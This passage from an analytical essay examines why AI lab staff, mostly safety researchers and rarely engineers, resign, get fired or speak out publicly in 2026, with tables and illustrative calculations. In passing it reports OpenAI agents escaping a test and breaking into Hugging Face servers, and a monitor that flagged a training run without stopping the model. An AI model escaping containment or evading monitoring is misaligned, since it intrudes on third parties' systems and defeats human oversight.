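| Tomek Korbak | OpenAI, safety researcher | Unclear | Fired, about October 1 | The firings discourage open disagreement |
| Jasmine Wang | OpenAI, safety program manager | Since 2025 | Fired, about October 1 | Same letter |
| Mikita Balesni | OpenAI, safety researcher | Under 4 years | Fired, about October 1 | Same letter |

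OpenAI also dismissed a vice president of product policy after disagreements over a proposed "adult mode", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by the newsletter Memorandum. The order of events doesn't show that the disagreements were the reason. An executive who objects inside a company and then leaves without publishing anything won't appear in a table like this one.

### Four resignations

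Sharma posted his resignation letter on X. Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026) quotes his warning about "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. The website Future Humanism found parts of the letter eccentric and took its central claim to be that institutional pressures routinely override safety values.

A day after Sharma resigned, Hitzig explained in the *New York Times* why she had left OpenAI. She objected to its plans for advertising, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026). Both Intelligibberish and Memorandum present her as part of an exodus of safety staff, although her job title was research scientist and her complaint was about how the company would make money. If journalists describe anyone who leaves with a warning as a safety employee, they will exaggerate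 how many critics come from safety teams.

Press reports have called Coxon both a researcher and an engineer. "Pretraining researcher" is the most accurate description, because he wrote in his resignation thread that he had spent three years "doing pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic". He may well have written a lot of code too, as many researchers do. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge dataset. Coxon therefore worked on making models more capable and had no formal responsibility for their safety.

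He accused both labs of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses humans. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic understood them but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first. He urged researchers at the labs to call for different conditions, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

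Coxon is 27, and KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN report, calls him "relatively junior". His thread gained attention after a more senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, replied that he was right. Hubinger is Anthropic's alignment science lead, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at under 10% over the next decade, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. He later added that present systems pose little risk of this kind. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had always been open about the risks and had built some of the industry's strongest safeguards.

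The thread reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). A month later, Coxon testified to the New York City Council that the companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes" (AFP's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026)).

He disclosed no particular breach, although AFP calls him a whistleblower. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but was worried about what it might do under pressure. His thread is better described as public dissent, though Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing might cover it if one regards the race itself as an immoral practice.

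Robinson, by contrast, led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, adds that he led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches. It also reports that he was still advertising for an editor to join his team on September 10.

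In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. One of his examples was from July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 新智元 reports that he also described a later training run in which a monitoring system raised an alarm but didn't stop the model, and a person ended the run two and a half hours later.

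Robinson thinks AI labs should borrow methods from nuclear power and aviation. He wrote that he had never met an OpenAI colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures. A week later, Robinson repeated on NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

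### The October dismissals

Two days before Robinson's resignation became public, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch's article on the resignation reported no connection to the dismissals.

OpenAI gave its reasons in general terms. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to the Hugging Face investigation or to METR, which it had brought in to examine the incident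 (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

The three dispute this. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking information to the press about a less easily monitored model design, and say they believe they never went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They published the letter on October 8 but addressed it to three of OpenAI's own oversight and advisory bodies. Their replies to the allegations differ from person to person:

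- Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation. He says OpenAI told him, orally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. The letter says he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing at the time.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had received access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and told the executive within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.
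- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. The letter says that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept his managers informed and discussed the work with board members and executives. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute from these statements. OpenAI was still writing its policies, which supports Korbak if no clear rule existed, but a company investigating a serious security failure also has good reason to restrict what employees share. OpenAI hasn't published the IT records, which could confirm or refute Wang's account, or the material Balesni sent to other companies, which could help outsiders judge whether it was sensitive. It may have legal reasons for saying little about former employees, or it may not want to reveal the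 information it accuses them of mishandling.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, accepted that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he thought that what kind of information was involved was crucial to judging whether such a drastic step was justified, and that OpenAI had said too little about it. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reports his comments in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

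The three also say that the firings, and the rumors that followed, have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them, because employees' fear depends on how likely they think retaliation is. An OpenAI employee who doesn't know which rule the three broke may conclude that any contact with outside evaluators is dangerous. She would have less to fear if OpenAI could show that they broke a specific, well-known rule.

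The evidence for a chilling effect comes mainly from the three themselves, who have an obvious interest in the matter. Robinson published his essay after the news of the firings, but he had already resigned, so it doesn't show what current employees felt able to say. OpenAI's internal records would be a better test. If fear had increased, Dahl and Knepper's model suggests that those records would show fewer but more serious reports.

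### Choosing to speak and speaking after a dismissal

Robinson and Coxon decided to give up their jobs and criticize their employers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had already lost their jobs when they decided to criticize OpenAI, so they had no salary left to lose by speaking. They also had a new reason to speak, because the company had publicly accused them of misconduct. People who would never have criticized the company while they worked there might still publish a letter to clear their names.

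The three say they were doing ordinary safety work with permission, and OpenAI says they mishandled information. Neither side describes what the three did before the firing as whistleblowing, so counting them as employees who chose to expose their employer would contradict both accounts.

Their letter is also milder than Coxon's thread. They write that OpenAI "was much more than a job" and that until the previous week they could raise concerns and disagree openly. They ask the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules for working with outside organizations. This resembles the loyalty that Westin found among corporate whistleblowers. But people who hope to repair their reputations or protect colleagues who remain also have a reason to sound loyal. Wang was blunter in her own post, where she warned employees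 who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups that they "could be next".

### Where the research fits and where it doesn't

Five of the seven had jobs that required them to look for dangers in AI systems, which fits the research on role responsibility. But of the four who resigned, only Sharma and Robinson clearly had such jobs. If safety and policy staff make up 10% of employees, four employees picked at random would include at least two safety or policy staff about 5% of the time. This is weak evidence for a link, particularly since journalists may pay more attention when someone from a safety team quits.

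Robinson's case shows how a job can lead someone to criticize their employer. As OpenAI launched new models, he had to explain to the public how it had dealt with their risks, so he was unusually well placed to judge its methods. Coxon had no such duty. He learned about the risks by working on the models and talking to colleagues, as thousands of other technical employees could, so role responsibility can't explain why he spoke out and most of them didn't.

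Coxon's thread reads like a statement of moral conviction, but so does the reply from Hubinger, who stayed. Both men believe that AI could kill everyone and that Anthropic isn't ready for superintelligence, but they differ over what to do about it. By Coxon's account, people at Anthropic think less responsible companies would build the technology anyway if Anthropic stopped. Employees may see either staying or leaving as a moral duty, depending on whether they accept that argument. A survey of only how strongly employees felt about the danger therefore wouldn't predict which of them would resign.

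Hubinger did not have to leave to speak, either. The Associated Press reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. In February, another Anthropic researcher told the *New Yorker* that he often wonders whether "maybe we should just stop" (Tech Brew's *AI employee exits safety ethics* (2026)). Employees may be safe saying that AI is dangerous at a company whose chief executive says so himself. Accusing that company of breaking a promise or misleading regulators would be riskier. The comments show that Anthropic employees can discuss some risks in public, but they don't show how the company would treat a more damaging disclosure.

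Robinson seems less concerned with right and wrong than with sound engineering. According to Bloomberg, he wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". He complained that they were using a method unsuited to a dangerous technology. He may also have strong moral views, but have thought that a practical argument would persuade more readers.

The evidence on tenure is also mixed. Coxon's four months at Anthropic fit the link that Vadera and colleagues saw between short tenure and external reporting. Robinson's case doesn't fit. He described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" and had written some of the procedures himself, so ignorance of the proper channels can't explain why he went to *The Atlantic*. But OpenAI has grown so quickly that three and a half years counts as long service there, whereas many older studies covered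 government departments where people stay for decades.

Coxon's tenure is also hard to interpret, because he was new to Anthropic but had already spent more than two and a half years at OpenAI and knew the industry well. He lacked standing at Anthropic, but the reaction to his thread shows how a more senior employee can lend it. Without Hubinger's reply, far fewer people might have read the thread.

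It is uncertain whether most of the four raised their concerns inside the company first. Coxon mentions no complaint to a manager in his thread or his Axios interview. Employees who report a concern internally usually tell leaders about something they don't know or would prefer to ignore. But Coxon says executives and senior researchers at the labs privately share his fears, so he could hardly have alerted them to the danger, though he could have argued that they should slow down.

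Robinson wrote that people at OpenAI were so rushed that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes, and he concluded that the pressure for safety had to come from outside. Haugen, by contrast, complained that Facebook's managers ignored specific warnings.

### Equity and timing

Some readers suspected that the critics had waited until they were rich. 爱范儿 quotes one who wanted everyone leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they owned and how much they had sold. Another, on the forum Hacker News, mocked the critics as saying that they had made enough money in AI to speak freely about it. These readers could be right, since the earlier example showed why employees might wait for their shares to vest.

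Coxon, by contrast, left Anthropic after four months, though Mills reports that employees' stock doesn't start to vest until they have stayed for six. By that formula, leaving and speaking immediately was apparently worth more to him than the shares he would have received two months later. Or he may simply have been unable to bear the work any longer. Giving up the equity also made him more credible, since he could say that he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation.

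He had some resources because he kept his equity in OpenAI. He stood to lose money if his criticism hurt the whole industry, though he might conceivably have gained if it hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI, its main rival. Knowing the size of the others' holdings would help show whether wealth made it easier for them to speak, but not whether their criticism was right.

### Safety organizations as an outside option

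An employee who loses her job at an AI lab can look for work at another. Korbak and Coxon, for example, had each worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety staff can also go to the growing number of nonprofits, research organizations and government institutes that test AI systems or study their risks.

All three of the fired employees had worked at such places. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people. Korbak had worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Wang had led a team there. Wang had moved in both directions: she interned at OpenAI in 2019, went to the institute and returned to OpenAI in 2025. One of the former OpenAI employees released from an exit agreement in 2024 had moved to METR.

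These jobs could matter most if other labs are reluctant to hire an employee who has spoken out. The next table applies Dahl and Knepper's expected-loss formula to an employee who earns $8,000 a week and has a 50% chance of losing her job if she speaks. A rival lab would pay her $7,800 a week. If no rival hires her, she has a 90% chance of an offer from a safety nonprofit at $4,000 a week. If she finds no job, she would receive a benefit of $535 a week. These figures are illustrative.

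| Chance that a rival lab hires her after she speaks | Expected weekly loss without nonprofits | Expected weekly loss with nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $282 | $204 |
| 30% | $2,643 | $1,551 |

The nonprofits reduce her expected loss by only $78 a week if rivals don't mind her criticism, but by about $1,090 a week, or 14 times as much, if most rivals avoid her. A product engineer with the same salary may not have this protection, because few safety nonprofits need someone to build a payment system.

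Comparing only money may also understate the difference. A safety researcher who cares mainly about reducing risk can continue that work at an institute, perhaps with more freedom to publish, but a pretraining researcher who wants to train the largest models can do so only at the handful of companies he has just criticized.

However, the 2026 cases don't show that safety organizations made anyone more willing to speak. The letter from Korbak and colleagues doesn't name a next employer for any of them, and they had little choice about leaving OpenAI. Coxon spoke without a background in safety research. Robinson had been a visiting scientist at Cornell and had taught at Apple University, Apple's internal training program, so he may have had alternatives outside the safety field.

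Former lab employees may not be able to rely fully on safety organizations for work either, because some of these organizations need the labs' cooperation. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation, and the three fired employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end that relationship or restrict auditors' access. An organization in METR's position might hesitate to hire a former employee whom a lab had publicly accused of mishandling information.

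Earlier ties to these organizations might lead to dismissals as well as soften their consequences. Someone who has worked at a government institute may feel loyal to the wider safety field as well as to her employer, much like the people van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto describe, who choose between narrow and wide loyalties. She may also know more outsiders she trusts, and her employer may give her the job of working with them. Korbak and Balesni both had that kind of work, which gave them more occasions to share information and so more chances for a dispute about what they could share.

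Researchers could separate these effects by comparing safety staff where the number of outside jobs suddenly changes with safety staff elsewhere. Suppose a government opened a large AI institute in one city and hired people without regard to whether they had criticized a lab. If safety staff at labs in that city then became more outspoken than those elsewhere, while engineers in both places behaved as before, the new jobs would be a likely cause. Researchers would also have to count the people who took those jobs and said nothing, because the institute would also make it easier to leave quietly.

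## AI engineers: when they speak, and why they are heard less

None of the 13 former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter or the 2025 court brief worked in product or infrastructure engineering when they left, and the same is true of the seven people whose departures drew wide coverage in 2026. But engineers at technology companies do sometimes criticize their employers in public, alone or in large groups, and those cases suggest some reasons why they usually don't.

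### An engineer who sued

In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued the company and SpaceX. According to iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026), he says he repeatedly warned xAI's leaders about risks from its chatbot, Grok, and that xAI fired him for it. His concerns reportedly included misinformation, bias, security flaws and harmful outputs. He had been due to discuss some of them inside the company before his job ended. When he sued, no court had tested his claims, and xAI had not responded in detail.

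Kim says he first raised the problem internally. If xAI had kept him on, the public might never have heard of him, whether or not the company acted on his warnings. Like the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, he no longer had a salary to lose when he went public.

A lawsuit also has advantages over a statement to the press. It can win compensation, and US law generally protects people from defamation claims over what they allege in court filings. An engineer who would never write an essay about her employer might still sue over her own dismissal.

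The case is weak evidence about engineers as a group. iTech Post calls Kim an engineer but doesn't say which team he was on, so he may have worked on safety.

### Protests over military work

Engineers have protested against military contracts in much larger numbers. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees, including dozens of senior engineers, signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google later did not renew the contract. In 2019, Microsoft employees wrote a similar letter against a contract to supply headsets to the US Army, but Microsoft kept the contract.

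More recently, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a petition against the use of their companies' AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that can kill without human oversight (Lee, 2026).

An engineer can object to a military contract based on what she reads in the news, without access to secret test results. She may also feel responsible because her own code could end up in a weapon. Military work isn't any one team's area, whereas engineers may think their safety colleagues are better qualified to talk about the risks of advanced AI.

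Signing with thousands of others is safer than speaking alone, since a company can't easily dismiss a large part of its staff. But acting as a group doesn't protect employees in every kind of protest. Google fired dozens of employees in 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In April 2025, Ibtihal Aboussad, a software engineer on Microsoft's AI platform, was filmed interrupting the company's 50th-anniversary event to accuse it of supplying AI to Israel's military. Microsoft fired her too, although she was part of a wider campaign by its workers.

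### A petition with the companies' support

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest recent statement by AI lab employees, appeared on July 28. It argues that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

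The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. People can therefore sign it whether or not they think AI is already moving too fast. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, signed but insisted that the US should not slow down while its competitors advance. His colleague Leo Gao signed because he thinks the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

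More than 1,200 people signed within days. By October, 394 of the signatories were OpenAI employees, according to Korbak and colleagues. That is between 4% and 9% of OpenAI's staff, depending on which estimate of its size is used. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000. thezvi quotes a LinkedIn figure of 10,473 for late July, which may include people who don't work there full-time.

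Signing the petition involved little risk. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language (Axios, 2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. The signatories blamed competition in general and didn't accuse any company of wrongdoing, so signing barely counts as public dissent. Some went further in their personal comments. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

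OpenAI employees signed the new petition more openly, which reflects the lower risk. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter withheld their names. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in a file also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the new petition's public list on the day it appeared. By then 330 OpenAI employees had signed, only 57 of them (17%) anonymously. Their employer supported the petition, but some of the 57 may have worried about online abuse or future employers.

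Even with the companies' approval, at least nine in ten OpenAI employees didn't sign. Some probably disagreed with the request, and others may never have seen it. thezvi thinks the organizers focused on the most senior staff.

### Jobs on the petition

The list allows only a rough count by job. Of the 273 OpenAI employees who gave their names by July 28, 125 listed no job, and another 67 listed only "Member of Technical Staff", a title many AI labs give to both researchers and engineers. The other 81 listed a recognizable area of work. The table compares them with the people in the two previous sections.

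| Group | People | Safety or policy | Research or model training | Infrastructure, product or other engineering | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former OpenAI staff on the 2024 letter and 2025 brief | 13 | 13 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Widely covered departures of 2026 | 7 | 5 (71%) | 2 (29%) | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* with a recognizable job | 81 | 20 (25%) | 29 (36%) | 20 (25%) | 12 (15%) |

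The 20 engineers include people who work on infrastructure, robotics, security, mobile apps and OpenAI's coding product. SQ Magazine puts engineers at about a third of OpenAI's staff, so their representation ratio on the petition is about 0.7. This is very rough, since SQ Magazine may count engineers differently, but it is far above the zero in the other two groups. Engineers signed at Google too, where more than 20 signatories call themselves software engineers.

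Safety and policy staff are still over-represented. The next table combines Zico Kolter's figure of about 200 safety staff with both estimates of total staff.

| Safety and policy share of OpenAI signatories | Ratio if OpenAI has 10,473 staff | Ratio if OpenAI has 4,500 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3% (20 of all 273 named) | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 25% (20 of the 81 with a recognizable job) | 13 | 5.6 |

The upper row is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody with a missing or vague job title works on safety. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni do, but they signed without naming their specialism. The lower row could be too high if safety staff were more likely than engineers to mention their team on a petition about AI risk.

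Engineers are probably rarer among people who speak in small groups or alone, but the cases are too few and too closely connected to show by how much. None of the 20 speakers who were more critical was an engineer. If engineers make up 25% of the people willing to speak, and the 20 decided independently, the probability of finding no engineers among them is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. But many of the 20 knew one another, and three spoke only after OpenAI fired them. If they amount to five independent decisions, the probability is $0.75^5$, or about 24%.

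The petition's signatories have similar ties. At least nine also appear in *Individual Signatories*, which lists supporters of an international call for "red lines" that AI must not cross. That list, too, includes Google software engineers and an AI product manager.

Coxon, Robinson and the three fired researchers had all signed *Pacing the Frontier* by July 28, and they left their labs in September or October. The other two people in the table of departures had already resigned in February. In at least these five cases, the same people signed with colleagues and spoke alone. Nearly all the other signatories did no more than sign.

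### Six explanations

An employee becomes known for speaking out only if she notices a problem, judges it to be wrong, acts on it, goes outside the company and gets public attention. A difference at any of these steps could explain why engineers are rarer than safety staff among employees known for speaking out. The table lists six possible explanations and a prediction that follows from each.

| Explanation | Step | Prediction |
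|---|---|---|
| Engineers see less of the evidence | Seeing | They speak mostly about public matters or their own work |
| They hold different beliefs | Judging it wrong | Given the same evidence, they worry less than safety staff |
| Reporting is not their job | Acting | Engineers who move to a safety team become readier to speak |
| They have more to lose | Going outside | Among equally worried people, those with more at stake speak less |
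| Managers listen to them | Going outside | Their internal objections lead to changes more often |
| Reporters overlook them | Being heard | They are rarer in news stories than among all who speak |

### Evidence and duty

Korbak and colleagues, who were defending their own profession after losing their jobs, write that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". This must be true for some risks. A team that tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon will know the result before the engineers who maintain the billing system, who may never learn it.

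Engineers see other things first, such as the automation of AI research, which is what the petition is about. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote in a comment on the petition that AI models do more of his team's work every month, including building infrastructure and optimizing code. The engineers who used to do that work by hand can see the change without a safety evaluation.

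The evidence fits the prediction fairly well. Engineers have joined protests about military contracts they could read about and a petition about a change they could see. In his comment on the petition, Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited the Hugging Face break-in, which was already in the news. But these subjects also differ from secret test results in other ways. For example, people feel strongly about war.

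Research on auditors suggests that a sense of duty also matters. An engineer who worries about a model may assume that somebody on the safety team is dealing with it, and that it would be presumptuous of her to warn the public. A petition partly removes this obstacle, because when a colleague sends her a link, she only has to decide whether she agrees, not whether it is her responsibility to start something.

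This could explain why engineers make up about a quarter of the OpenAI signatories with a recognizable job but none of the lone critics. However, signing the petition was also much safer than criticizing alone, so the comparison can't show whether duty or fear explains the difference. A better test would compare petitions that carry the same risk but reach employees in different ways. If engineers sign a petition that organizers send to everyone, but rarely find and sign a similar one on their own, duty is the more likely explanation.

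### What engineers believe

Engineers may also keep quiet because they aren't very worried. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to be a disaster has little reason to take a job building it faster, unless she believes she can make it safer, in which case she might choose a safety team. If people sort themselves into jobs this way, engineers and safety researchers will disagree about the risks before they join the company.

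The largest survey of AI researchers offers only indirect evidence. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online to take part, and they analyzed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Asked for their single biggest worry about AI, about 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). About 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

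Researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, compared with 4%). Optimists may be more likely to choose industry, but people may also become more optimistic, or learn to sound optimistic, after they join a company.

O'Donovan and colleagues break down survey answers by sector, not by job, so they can't show whether engineers are less worried than safety staff. Their sample also represents AI lab staff poorly. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations, and infrastructure engineers who had never posted a paper could not have been invited.

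A researcher who had recently left an AI company gives a different impression. In CNN's report of September 16, 2026, which Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes at length, the researcher said that most people in the community "would say there's some chance of it killing everyone". That doesn't necessarily contradict the survey. A person can think that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and still name misinformation as their main worry, because it is already happening. The survey is also two years older, and the researcher may mix mostly with people who share these fears.

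The comments on *Pacing the Frontier* show that some technical staff outside safety teams are frightened. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. But only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left a comment, and the comments don't include anyone who chose not to sign. To measure how beliefs differ by job, researchers would have to survey a random sample of lab employees.

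### Pay, equity and leverage

Nearly everyone at a leading AI lab has a lot of money at stake. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025 and spent £258 million on them. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a summary of a *Guardian* story, puts salaries at £87 million of this and shares at £168 million, or about £1.5 million in shares per person.

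The research on stock options suggests that sums like these could keep people quiet. But money can explain why engineers speak less often than safety researchers only if engineers have more to lose, and the UK figures don't show this because they are averages for the whole staff. If both groups receive similar packages, equity may still help explain why so few people in either group speak.

Engineers may have less to lose than safety researchers in one respect, because companies in every industry need people who can run large computer systems. An infrastructure engineer whom every AI lab refused to hire could still work at a bank or an online retailer. She would probably give up a lot of equity, but she would not have to change profession. A safety researcher could fall back on nonprofits and government institutes, which usually pay less.

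What people say about their equity is a weak guide to what they would do. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving AI. He expected many colleagues to feel the same, but nobody has offered them that trade. An engineer who speaks out is sure to lose something but can't know whether her statement will change anything.

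Staff told CNN that they expect to lose leverage as AI gets better at training and improving itself. The former lab researcher said companies will be able to replace many employees with models that do the job as well. Threats to resign would then have little effect. Engineers could lose leverage early if AI takes over coding and infrastructure work before the rest of AI research.

Employees who expect to lose leverage have a reason to speak soon, but that reason may not outweigh their equity. As in the earlier vesting example, the loss could make employees with little unvested equity more outspoken and permanently silence some of the others.

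### Objections that stay inside

Because labs depend on their engineers, engineers may be able to settle disputes privately, as senior staff with access to leaders can. If engineers do this more often than safety staff, they will have fewer reasons to go to a newspaper.

The petition weakly supports this idea. An OpenAI engineer who wanted the world to be able to slow AI down found that the company's chief scientist and chief research officer had signed the same text, so she had no need to denounce them. But a company gives up much less by agreeing with a general request to the government than by acting on a complaint about its own model. If Kim's allegations are true, xAI's leaders heard his warnings and then got rid of him.

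Some evidence also suggests that public pressure works better than private access. Dozens of people in the industry publicly supported Coxon's thread in September, and CNN reported that much of the pressure on AI companies was coming from their own staff. That month, while the staff's worries were on the front pages, Altman and Musk agreed to Amodei's proposal to place independent watchdogs inside AI companies. Other events, such as the Hugging Face break-in, may have mattered more.

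This explanation is the hardest of the six to test from outside, because it concerns complaints that lead to changes inside the lab without becoming public. Each lab could test it by counting internal objections by team and recording how many led to a change. The count would have to include objections raised in chat messages and meetings, since an engineer who persuades her manager in conversation won't file a report.

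### How reporters choose and describe people

News coverage of *Pacing the Frontier* could easily give readers the impression that few ordinary engineers signed it. Fortune (2026) named Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and a head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, called the signatories "top staffers". Reporters had good reason to mention famous people first, and Fortune reported that more than 1,200 employees had signed. But readers had to go through the full list to find the mobile developer and the network engineer.

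Later coverage often used the word "researchers". The headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) said that researchers wanted a bigger say on safety. The web title of Perrigo's (2026) *Time* cover story, *The AI Tipping Point*, used the same word for OpenAI and Anthropic employees. Job titles at the labs make such descriptions hard to check. A reporter can't tell from the title "Member of Technical Staff" whether a source designs experiments or keeps servers running, and "researcher" sounds more authoritative.

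Reporters' choice of sources can leave engineers underrepresented in news coverage even if everyone quoted is labeled correctly. Suppose a lab has 1,000 engineers and 100 safety staff, and 20 of the engineers and 10 of the safety staff criticize the company on social media. Reporters look for critics with relevant expertise, so they quote five of the safety staff but only two of the engineers.

| Invented example | Staff | Criticize the company | Appear in the news |
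|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| Safety staff | 100 | 10 (10%) | 5 (5%) |

In this example, engineers are two-thirds of the critics but fewer than a third of the people in the news. Safety staff are five times as outspoken as engineers, but press coverage makes them look 25 times as outspoken.

The real data suggest the same thing, since engineers are more visible on the petition than in coverage of individual critics. But signing the petition was also safer than speaking out individually. A fairer comparison would take all public posts by lab employees after an event such as Coxon's resignation, identify each author's job, and check whom reporters quoted. It would probably show that reporters' choices explain only part of the gap. Reporters gave a great deal of attention to Coxon, who didn't work on safety, and would presumably have done the same for an infrastructure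 engineer who wrote an equally dramatic thread.

Many large companies require employees to get permission before they speak to a reporter, which may also help explain why engineers are heard less. Safety and policy staff often publish papers and meet outsiders as part of their jobs, so they may already know how to get that permission and how much they can say. Someone who works on a secret data center has less practice at this and knows more that must stay confidential. US labor law protects most employees below management level when they discuss pay and working conditions with the press, but it may not cover complaints about a model's safety. To show that media rules contribute to the gap, researchers would need the labs' policies and a record of whose requests the labs approve.

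The website for the *Pacing the Frontier* petition states that all comments are personal and don't necessarily represent any company's views. One signatory, a project manager at Meta, still added his own disclaimer.

Some employees will talk to a reporter but not for publication. The AI/Labor Report quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who said her sources inside leading labs voiced extreme concern in private about AI's effect on jobs but "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". The newsletter describes this gloomy private view as common among engineers, investors and founders. Sun's sources may have been more cautious about discussing unemployment than other risks. But if engineers often behave this way, reporters could interview as many of them as safety researchers and still have far less to print.
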